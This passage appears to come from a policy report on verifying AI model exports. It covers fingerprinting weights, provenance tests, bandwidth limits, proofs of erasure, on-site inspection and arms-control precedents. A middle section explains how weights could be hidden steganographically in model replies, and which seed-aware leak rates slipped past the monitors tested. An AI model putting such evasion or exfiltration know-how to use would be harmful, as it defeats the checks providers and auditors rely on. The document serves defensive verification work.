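Sampling queries follows the same arithmetic as sampling pieces of a file. If the recipient answers 0.1% of its queries with an altered model, the auditor has to draw 2,995 at random for a 95% chance of including one of them. The auditor could still miss the altered reply, because methods that average scores over many tokens can hide one bad reply among hundreds of good ones. The auditor should therefore score each long reply separately as well as the whole batch.

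These numbers hold only if the log is complete, and the recipient writes the log. The auditor can require a hash of each query and reply as the recipient serves it, and choose later which ones to inspect. The recipient then can't rewrite a reply after the auditor chooses it, but it can still answer a query without logging it. The power signature may not reveal this, because an unlogged query looks like permitted work.

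Proofs and attestations have the same limit, because each one covers only a particular reply or a particular machine. Server 53 could answer every challenge, attest the right hash and pass every recomputation while server 54 ran an altered version for users the auditor never sees. The auditor can address this by requiring every server in the registry to take part, but these checks would still not detect a copy of the weights on an unregistered machine, because the auditor cannot require that machine to take part.

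## Detecting copies of the weights

To run the model on an unregistered machine, a recipient only has to copy the files, and copying leaves the originals exactly as they were. Let *C* mean that the recipient has made a secret copy, and *M* that the files on its disks match the manifest. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a copy after the check:

*P(C | M) / P(no C | M) = [P(C) / P(no C)] × [P(M | C) / P(M | no C)].*

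A match is equally likely whether or not the recipient made a copy, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. An auditor who put the chance of a secret copy at 10% before hashing the files should still put it at 10% after a match, or after daily matches for five years.

If a suspicious model turns up on a website, the provider can test whether it came from the transferred weights, and perhaps which recipient's copy it came from. But the model may not appear until years after the leak, or ever, if the thief keeps it private. Detecting a leak while it is happening requires monitoring the data leaving the site.

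### A marked copy for each recipient

A provider with several recipients can give each one a slightly different version of the weights and register each version's hashes. The differences should show in the model's answers, because the provider may only be able to send questions to a leaked copy. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train the model to give secret replies to secret prompts. Each mark pairs an ordinary-looking 16-token prompt with the one-token reply expected from the marked copy.

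A random reply to a normal sentence makes a distinctive mark, but teaching a model many such replies damages it, and performance fell sharply beyond 256 marks. Prompts made of random tokens do less damage, but a host can easily filter them out. Nasery and colleagues instead rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. The reply is then plausible but unusual, and the model needs only a small adjustment to produce it.

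Researchers put 24,576 marks into Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in performance, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed. In another test, over 60% of 8,192 marks still worked after the model was fine-tuned on a standard set of instructions. There is a trade-off between the durability of the marks and the quality of the model. With 1,024 marks, training that protected the model's general ability raised its benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but reduced the share of marks that survived fine-tuning from 97% to 77%. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, while the example's 1 TiB would hold about 550 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

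A large number of marks protects against false accusations. A model made without knowledge of the secret choices matches each mark at most one time in *k*, where *k* is the number of candidate replies (here three). If the auditor tries *M* marks and accuses the host when more than *m* match, then

*false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).*

The bound is below one in a million with 100 marks and a cut-off of 60 matches, but it is 24% with 10 marks and a cut-off of 6, which is too high to support an accusation. Testing also uses up marks, because the host sees the prompts and can block them next time. At 100 marks per test, 8,192 marks would last for 81 tests.

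A match identifies which delivered copy the weights came from, but not who was responsible for the leak. An outsider may have stolen the weights from the recipient, or the weights may have leaked from the provider, which keeps a backup of every version it delivers. The provider should at least give the auditor a commitment to the list of marks at the handover, so that nobody can later accuse it of inventing them. The list must stay secret from the recipient, who could otherwise remove the marks by further training.

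### Recipients who pool their copies

Two recipients can compare their copies, look for prompts that the copies answer differently, and suppress those answers. This could hide all the marks if each mark were in only one copy.

Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each mark to a random subset of the copies. Copies that share a mark give the same reply to it, so comparing them does not expose it. In their simulation, the provider had 2,048 copies and 2,048 marks, and gave each mark to each copy with probability 0.243, so each copy had about 500 marks. Three colluding recipients would have about 29 marks in common (2,048 × 0.243³). The auditor gives each copy a point for each of its marks that appears in the suspect's answers. If only those 29 appear, each colluding copy scores 29 and an uninvolved copy scores about 7.

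In the simulation, more than 2,048 marks were almost always enough to identify at least one of the three, though not necessarily all of them. The mathematical guarantee assumes that whenever all the group's copies give the same reply, the group returns it. The number of marks needed rises steeply with the size of the group, but only slowly with the number of copies issued. Nasery and colleagues argue that large groups are unlikely, because answering each query with *K* models takes *K* times as much computation. They leave combinations of attacks, such as pooling followed by fine-tuning, to future work.

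### Comparing the suspect's weights

If a suspect has fine-tuned a stolen model even briefly, the hashes of the files will not match the original's. An auditor who obtains the files may still be able to identify the copy with a statistical test, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the weights' original structure in place.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) detects copies using the order of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements within each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's answers. It comes from the random numbers that the weights started with, and it persists through training. Unit 500 of a fine-tuned copy therefore still resembles unit 500 of the original, whereas in a model trained from a different random start, the most similar unit could be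 anywhere in the layer.

The test pairs up the *h* units of a layer in the two models by similarity, notes the difference in position *dᵢ* for each pair, and computes the rank correlation

*r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).*

*r* is close to 1 for a derived model and close to 0 for an independent one. The test converts *r* into a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models were independent, and combines the p-values from all the layers. Under standard training methods the p-value is exact, so the auditor can choose the false-positive rate. An auditor who reports a link only when the p-value is below one in a million has at most a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly linking two independent models. This holds whatever data the models were trained on, and the auditor doesn't have to trust whoever trained the suspect model.

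Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same design, 210 pairs in all, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was trained on another 750 billion tokens after the split. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

A thief can defeat the exact test by rearranging a copy's internals. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that withstands this, works across different model designs and can identify which layers were reused. It still detected the link between two models after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Its output behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but there is no proof that it is one, and 141 pairs are too few to establish a false-positive rate of one in a million.

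Both tests classify a model trained on another model's answers as independent if its training started from its own random weights. That is correct for an audit of copied weights, though the provider's terms may also forbid such training.

### Testing a suspect through its answers

More often, the suspect model runs on somebody else's server and the auditor can only query it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the fact that a model memorizes texts from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. The provider takes a sample of its training texts, estimates the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether that probability rises with the text's place in the training order. If the provider shuffled the texts at random before training, an unrelated model would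 show this trend only by chance, so the test's p-value is also exact.

The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for one family of models and 5 million for others. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three models that came closest to evading detection had become much worse at predicting text, which removed much of the reason to steal them.

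The provider must have kept its training order, so that record is a useful addition to the baseline. The provider may not want to show the record to an auditor, for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

A much smaller test uses only 40 multiple-choice questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects questions on which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model does not give. The suspect model gets each question with the options in four different orders, and the test counts how often it makes the original's mistake. In one comparison, a fine-tuned relative gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate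 of 1%.

Four older tests scored only 7% to 19% on the same pairs, partly because the prompt format differed between the original and the suspect. When Zhang and colleagues used the same format for both, the best older test reached 82%. One of the four, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), checks whether two models choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports much better results for this test on a different set of models, so the test's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the conditions.

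| Test | What the auditor needs | False positives | Related models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Suspect's weights | Auditor chooses the rate | 69 of 69 pairs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Many queries and the provider's training order | Auditor chooses the rate | All but six of more than 40, at about 10⁻⁸ |
| Zhang and colleagues | 160 answers | 1% | 87.8% |
| Nikolic and colleagues, as rerun in *Witness Overlap* | Answers to ordinary prompts | 1 in 2,400 pairs | 146 of 160 pairs |

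The multiple-choice test's 1% false-positive rate is too high for searching the internet. If an auditor screened 10,000 models, 10 of which were derived from the provider's, the test would flag about 9 of the derived models and 100 others. It is better suited to choosing which models to check with an exact test. Zhang and colleagues say that their scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement, and they did not test models altered to evade detection.

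A positive result links the suspect model to the provider's model, but not to a particular recipient's copy. If five recipients have the same weights, the provider still needs a distinct mark in each copy to tell them apart. If the provider built its model on an openly released one, many other models legitimately built on it may also test positive.

### How long 1 TiB takes to leave

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows a leak without having to recognise the copy. Transferring *S* bytes at a permitted rate of *r* bits per second takes *t = 8S/r* seconds. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 first would cut the time to a quarter but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

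| Outgoing rate | Full weights, 1 TiB | 4-bit version, 256 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.4 hours | 37 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 102 days | 25 days |

A site that sends out only the model's answers can manage with a slow connection. A billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, come to 4 GB, or an average of 0.4 megabits per second. The recipient could therefore work under a limit of a few megabits per second, which leaves room for busy hours. A meter on the line would also help, because such a site normally takes nine months to send 1 TiB.

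But the limit applies only to the line it is on, so a recipient with a second line, or an employee with a portable disk, can bypass it.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

An intruder who controls a server but can't open another connection could hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies. A model usually has several reasonable options for each next word, and the intruder can encode data by controlling which one it outputs. The text still reads normally, so filters for strange output may miss the hidden data.

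Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, adapt the seeded recomputation that auditors can use to detect a substituted model, and run it on a random sample of logged replies on a separate, trusted server. Usually only one token is acceptable at each position, and rounding makes a second one plausible about 2% of the time. If the set of acceptable tokens at position *t* is *Aₜ*, an intruder who wants to avoid detection can send at most

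*Σ log₂|Aₜ|*

bits. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit.

On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the data sent out. If a service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model undetected would take over 200 days instead of one. At the example's 4 GB a day, 0.5% would be 20 MB, and leaking 1 TiB would take about 150 years. The paper is inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate of 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

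Deciding when to raise an alarm is difficult, because 41% to 87% of honest replies contain at least one token that the rerun does not reproduce. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many replies into a running score. The score starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

*1 + λ(A − q),*

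where *A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding seldom causes and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and *λ* sets the size of the step. The full method averages seven such scores, for mismatches of increasing severity, and raises an alarm at 200. The chance that an honest server ever triggers an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, is at most 1%. That guarantee requires the queries, model and software to stay as they were when the monitor learned what honest replies look like.

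An intruder who did not know the seeds set off the alarm in every simulated run, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. An intruder who knew the seeds could keep to choices that rounding might explain. The monitor always caught such a leak at 0.026 bits per token on one Qwen model, after a median of 85 replies, but on another it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token in all 1,000 runs of 250 replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 check, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, and got false alarms in almost every honest run. They chose that rule themselves, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the evidence.

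Exfiltrating the example's weights would take about 800 years at 0.030 bits per token and a billion tokens a day. A 256-bit secret key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, so the monitor protects large files much better than small secrets.

These defences suit a company that fears a break-in. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy, and they exclude physical theft and side channels. In an export audit, however, the recipient may control all of these. A recipient that can carry a disk out doesn't need to hide weights in replies, so the monitoring mainly protects an honest recipient from thieves.

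### Proving that the weights are gone

When a contract ends or the provider retires a version, the recipient may have to delete the weights. A proof of secure erasure is a protocol that gives the auditor evidence that they were deleted. Typically, the device must fill its memory with new data and quickly compute a response that requires holding all of that data. If the response is correct, the memory had no room left for the old contents.

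The device can pass the test falsely if another machine helps it answer, so most designs assume that it is cut off from all others during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, show that the device need not be cut off if its communication with an outside helper is slow. That is hard to guarantee in a data centre, where fast links connect the machines. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, carried out the first practical tests and found such protocols feasible, with slow devices taking several seconds. The protocols they tested were meant for small, cheap internet-connected devices, not servers with terabytes of storage.

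Solid-state drives are also difficult to check because they can keep old data in areas that ordinary commands do not reach. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) describes reading every physical block as the most reliable check, but far too slow and expensive for regular use. At the end of a contract, destroying the drives in front of the auditor may be simpler.

All these methods apply only to particular pieces of memory. If the recipient presents 256 servers and the auditor watches every drive in them being destroyed, the auditor knows that those drives no longer hold the weights, but a copy that an employee made two years earlier would still exist. The provider should therefore keep its list of marks, its training order and the signed record of deletion long after the contract ends, in case a copy appears.

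## Auditing on premises the recipient controls

The recipient owns the building, so the auditor depends on the recipient at nearly every step of a visit, including getting in, finding the right rooms, switching on a server and explaining an empty slot. When the recipient shreds drives in front of the auditor, it has chosen which drives to shred. A recipient might cheat at only one step, so each row of the table assumes dishonesty at one step only.

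| What the recipient controls | How it could cheat | What the auditor can still establish | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Keep the auditor at the gate | What connected chips sign remotely, and what outsiders' records show | Everything that needs a visit |
| Timing | Stall while staff bring hardware back or load the approved weights | Identity and integrity of the items during the visit | Where the accelerators were yesterday, and which weights they ran |
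| Choice of rooms | Leave a hall off the tour | Whether every listed accelerator is present, since the recipient must produce each one | Whether the site holds anything else |
| Power and network | Cut power to some racks, or forward the auditor's messages to another building | Labels, laboratory tests on removed boards, and the identity of any chip that replies | Whether the dead racks work, and which machine replied |
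| The computer that runs the check | Display the serial numbers and hashes the auditor hopes to see | Identity and firmware of accelerators, if the auditor verifies their signatures on its own machine | Which weights the servers are running |
| Staff who answer questions | Invent a repair or a customer | Everything the auditor measured | Why an item is missing, and who uses the rest |

A computer rigged to report false results undermines an audit of weights more than an audit of hardware, because a weight file, unlike an accelerator, can't produce a signature to identify itself. Even a correct response to a fresh challenge doesn't show which weights the servers are running.

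Delay also matters more for weights than it did for weapons. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, inspectors named the site only after landing in the country. The host then had up to nine hours to get them there. Hiding a missile and its launcher in that time is hard, but the recipient could replace an altered model on Server 53 with the approved one in less than an hour, then switch back after the inspection.

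### An instrument both sides can trust

An auditor who distrusts the recipient's computer can bring a separate device, but to hash a ministry's fine-tuned weights, the device has to read all of them. If the auditor then takes it home, the ministry can't be sure what is stored on it. Keeping the device in the ministry's building avoids this, but then the auditor can't be sure that nobody altered it overnight.

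Arms inspectors met a simpler version of this problem. Under the INF Treaty, escorts could examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival while the inspectors watched. Between visits, the equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers that neither side could open alone. At missile sites, the escorts took photographs at the inspectors' request with the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print. Someone from each side signed every measurement. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, kept the shared storage. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* provides for containers with the inspecting side's locks and seals, kept in a secure room on the host's territory that can be opened only with both sides present.

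These rules suited tape measures and scales, which an escort can look over in a minute, but nobody can check a processor with billions of transistors that way. The two sides could instead buy twenty identical computers from a shop that neither controls and draw one by lot for the audit. Each side would take some of the others apart in its own laboratory. A single rigged computer would have a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, and rigging all twenty would go undetected only if the other side's laboratory missed the alteration in every computer it took apart. This method protects both sides only as far as their laboratories can recognise a skilled alteration.

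The chosen computer should then stay in the building permanently, in a case that opens only with both sides' keys, and display only "match" or "no match". One such result a week for five years reveals at most 260 bits. That is enough to leak one encryption key, but the device would have to show false mismatches about half the time, and the host would notice. The host would also want a shielded room, since the computer could leak data by radio.

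Even a trusted computer can hash only the disk that somebody connects to it. Checking which weights are running requires monitoring the accelerators while they work. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have vetted, which would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Some versions could fit existing hardware, but the strongest would require redesigning the equipment around the chips. Baker and colleagues also propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure, where an auditor could rerun samples of the recipient's work. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order".

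They also argue that more physical access can often make up for immature technology. That is true, but the host will worry more about leaked secrets the longer inspectors spend beside the machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

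Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and accepted foreign inspectors close to sensitive equipment. If inspection methods are private and secure, he expects chip owners' concerns to be no greater than those diplomats have handled before. His argument is convincing for counting accelerators, which an inspector can do from the aisle. It is weaker for weights, because a device that hashes them must read the secret data itself, which is more access than arms inspectors needed to measure a missile's length.

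### Seals, enclosures and people on site

A seal lets an auditor rely on an earlier check. If the auditor tested server 53 in January and finds its seal intact in June, it doesn't need to open the server again, provided the recipient could not have removed and replaced the seal.

Seals are burdensome because servers need repairs. If the auditor sealed all 256 chassis, about nine accelerator replacements a year would each break a seal, and replacing failed fans, disks and power supplies would break more. After each repair, the auditor must either send someone or accept that it can't vouch for that server until the next visit. Seals also don't stop copying, since weights can leave a sealed server through its network cable.

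An enclosure extends the same idea to a whole machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments should demand hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that defeats it, and compares this standard with nuclear safeguards, the international checks on civilian nuclear material. The standard is sensible for accelerators, because an auditor who finds that a case has been opened can take the board away for examination. Evidence of tampering comes too late to protect weights or a device key, which a recipient can extract within a day of opening the case. Baker and colleagues still list the design and manufacture of suitable server enclosures among the unsolved problems, so nobody can yet give a reliable price.

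Scher and Thiergart would use security cameras to make sure that no chips leave, but the cameras would probably run on the recipient's electricity and send footage over its network. The recipient could then cut the power while it moves servers. The cameras should therefore have batteries and their own sealed storage, and any gap in the footage should prompt a visit.

Whether a recipient lets hardware samples leave for the laboratory will depend on what data they hold. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, so a ministry might let a board go after clearing its small permanent memory. A drive keeps its data without power, so the ministry will probably want to shred it on site, which would leave the auditor with no drive to examine in the laboratory.

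Permanent staff can respond to all of this as it happens. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or at least five employees once they have holidays. If each cost $200,000 a year with travel and housing, the total would be $1 million a year. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the example's accelerators would cost about $64 million. A permanent presence is therefore affordable at a large site but far too expensive for a customer with three servers. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the data centres used for the most demanding AI development would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less.

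The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, where they watched the gate that missiles had to leave through. The treaty's rules for inspecting sites allowed only an external look at structures and containers too small to hold a missile. Resident inspectors at a data centre could watch for servers in the same way. But the 4-bit copy of the example's weights is 256 GiB, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so inspectors looking for weights could not rule out containers by size.

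### Sites that nobody declared

These remedies work only in buildings that the auditor knows about, and a recipient can leave a building off its list.

According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed its older nuclear safeguards around the facilities that states declared, and these safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies, and newer agreements make it much easier for them to investigate a suspect site. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system, although there could be violations that nobody has discovered.

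South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, which had to judge whether the declaration was complete. In March 1993 President de Klerk announced that the country had once built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled them before joining. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have made, then compared that with the declared stock. A census of accelerators can use a chip maker's production records in the same way. The method doesn't work for weights, because it needs an upper limit on output and a file can be copied any number of times.

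Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because these may be hard to find and several small ones can work together on one model. For chips that are already untracked, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to places the host did not declare.

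The most useful records are the ones the recipient does not write. A repair firm might have logged a service call in Shenzhen for accelerator 417, which the registry lists in Johor. Suppliers of racks, cooling equipment and network switches know what they delivered and where. A recipient with a hidden hall of a hundred servers has to buy all of this equipment, though it can do so under another company's name.

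The electricity company's meter can reveal surplus equipment at a known site. The example's servers draw 2.6 megawatts at full load, or about 3.1 megawatts with a fifth added for cooling. If the building regularly draws 4 megawatts, something equal to about 77 more servers is running there, which could be older machines that the recipient declared at the handover. Missing equipment is easier to hide from the meter, since a recipient that had sold half its servers could replace their demand with electric heaters.

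Infrared satellite images can show the heat of an unlisted data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this usable for coarse detection, but notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. In its example, training the BLOOM model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is as much power as 15 of the example's servers use, and a large office building could hide it.

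A stolen copy of the weights needs much less. The 4-bit version fits on one server, which draws about as much power as four electric kettles. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, which is far stricter than any current law. Even that rule would allow a server with eight H100s, which could run the copy.

Informants could reveal such a server if enough people know about it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, with precedents in other fields. They can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of speaking up in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 64% when 50 people helped to build a secret hall, but 4%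 when two people copied the weights.

### Missiles on a list

The INF Treaty began with a baseline much like the one for an AI transfer. Each side declared where its missiles, launchers and supporting structures were, and inspectors then visited every declared facility to confirm the data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as the first arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union with such intrusive checks. According to International Information Programs, a US government information service, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. Counting every kind of inspection, the United States carried out 851 over the 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

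Few export controls could support that effort, and there are more accelerators than missiles. An ordinary INF team had at most ten inspectors and 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed. Ten inspectors working all 32 hours without sleep would put in 320 person-hours, slightly fewer than a full count of the example's 2,048 accelerators requires.

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, which sent the treaty to the US Senate, explains that inspectors could visit only specified locations where the missiles or their equipment were or had been. Some of these were in other countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that those countries therefore had to consent, although they were not parties to the treaty. An American auditor checking chips in a Malaysian data centre faces the same difficulty, even if the owner has signed a contract that allows visits.

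Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States accused Russia from 2013 of having a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and that Russia denied any violation. By then the treaty no longer let either side inspect the other. A contract that lets the provider audit for three years has a similar flaw, since the recipient may keep the accelerators for five years and a copy of the weights indefinitely.

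New START relied more on serial numbers. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Under its inspection annex, every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier that nobody was allowed to change. If a missile was in a launch canister, the canister had the same identifier. The earlier START treaty had already given inspectors the right to read identifiers on missiles for mobile launchers, according to the US Department of State's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*.

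Under New START, the inspected side applied the identifier with its own technology, and inspectors read it from a spot that the escort chose. Those terms were tolerable because a cheat would have wanted more missiles than it declared. An extra missile would have had either no identifier or one that was not on the list for that base, so an inspector who found it would have had evidence of a violation. The same terms would be risky for an export auditor. A recipient that has sold accelerators has fewer than it declared, so it needs substitutes that pass as the missing ones, and being able to make its own labels would help it do that.

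A registry of all the chips in a country would be closer to New START, since the concern in both cases is hardware that nobody listed. Secret copies of weights would also be unlisted, but they are harder to detect because they don't need the launcher, crew and base that a satellite or an informant might reveal in the case of a secret missile.

### Counting weapons in Ukraine

The United States also tracks weapons by serial number after giving them to friendly governments. Its Department of Defense (DoD) requires extra monitoring for certain items, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. Officials should count them within 90 days of arrival and once a year after that. The department's inspector general examined how this monitoring worked in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion.

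The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that counts were overdue in June 2023 for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in items. The causes included too few staff, restrictions on movement and a database without proper controls. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) adds that one inspector had to cover several logistics hubs in a neighbouring country, and that DoD policy kept inspectors away from the front line, where many of the weapons soon went.

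An overdue count does not mean that weapons were stolen. The Inspector General's figures show how much the department did not know, and he did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons. An AI auditor should also distinguish "not checked" from "missing", because a recipient can fairly object to being accused when the auditor lacked the staff to check.

Eleven months later, the overdue share had fallen from 60% to 12% of items, and the value of overdue items from $1 billion to $200 million, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). Much of the improvement came from the Ukrainian forces' own quarterly reports. When they reported a missile as fired or destroyed, American officials marked it inactive and took it off the overdue list. This was a reasonable arrangement with an ally at war,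 but it made the audit partly dependent on reports from the party being audited.

Ukrainian forces listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, and later found that they still had them. These look like honest wartime mistakes, but they also show that a recorded loss can go unchecked for months, which is what a dishonest recipient would need. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) found that the final report on a loss took an average of 301 days from the loss, about ten times as long as the rules allowed, counting only the reports that gave a date.

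The baseline was poor too. As late as June 2023, the agency that ran the database often first learned of a weapon when somebody counted it in Poland or Ukraine. If a crate had disappeared on the way, no list would have shown it. The database also held no inventory data for 30% of the weapons that other governments passed on to Ukraine. Nobody was responsible for telling the offices at both ends about a transfer. For resold AI servers, the buyer's countersignature in the registry would help close the same gap.

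The problem arose in Israel as well as Ukraine. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that the share of monitored items with proper records fell from 69% before the war in Gaza to 44% in November 2024. The Dayton Daily News describes the 44% as a share of the items available for inspection, so the two newspapers may be using slightly different measures.

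Accelerators are easier to track than these weapons in most ways, because they stay in racks, need power and cooling, and are not used up when they operate. A used Javelin leaves nothing to return, so the department had to accept a report, whereas a failed accelerator leaves a board that the manufacturer can ask for. But a well-funded programme with a friendly recipient still fell this far behind, so an export office that commits to annual counts of millions of chips should first work out who will do the counting. For weights, even a complete count of this kind would not reveal copies.

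### When the recipient refuses

The recipient may refuse to let the auditor in. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

A refusal is weaker evidence of diversion when honest recipients often refuse too. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of diversion at 10%, and half of guilty recipients would refuse an audit. If only 5% of honest recipients would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of diversion to 53%. But a defence ministry may have good reasons to keep foreigners out. If 40% of honest ministries would refuse, the chance rises only to 12%.

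The provider can make refusals more informative by resolving the legitimate reasons for them before the transfer. The two sides can agree on which rooms the auditor may see, how staff will cover secret equipment, and which instruments the auditor may bring. A recipient that accepts these terms and later refuses entry has more to explain. The terms also need a deadline, because otherwise the recipient can postpone the audit indefinitely without refusing it.

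If refusing an inspection is itself a breach, the auditor also does not have to prove a diversion that it was not allowed to look for. In August 2022 Russia exempted its bases from New START inspections, which the pandemic had already interrupted. The following January the United States declared Russia in breach for refusing inspections, without having to show that Russia had too many warheads. The declaration did not reopen the bases to inspectors, and a month later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

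Export law can impose a more practical penalty. The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a policy in October 2022 for cases where a government blocks a check on a company. After 60 days, the bureau can begin to place the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most controlled American goods. Sixty days is a reasonable time for diplomacy, but it also gives the company enough time to ship all its servers elsewhere.

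Contract penalties can take effect faster. The provider could stop supplying hardware, spare parts and new model versions as soon as a deadline passes, and it could hold a deposit. In the example, a 10% deposit would be $6.4 million, about ten times the purchase price of 20 accelerators, so a small theft would no longer be profitable. The deposit would not deter a government that wanted the weights enough to forfeit it. The provider also loses leverage as the recipient's need for further deliveries falls, and a recipient with working servers and a complete model may need very little.

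If the auditor does get in and finds 20 accelerators missing, the provider can demand them back, but whoever bought them is probably in another country, where the provider can't enforce the contract. Demanding the return of weights achieves even less, because the recipient could hand over a disk in good faith while the people it had sent the files to kept running the model.
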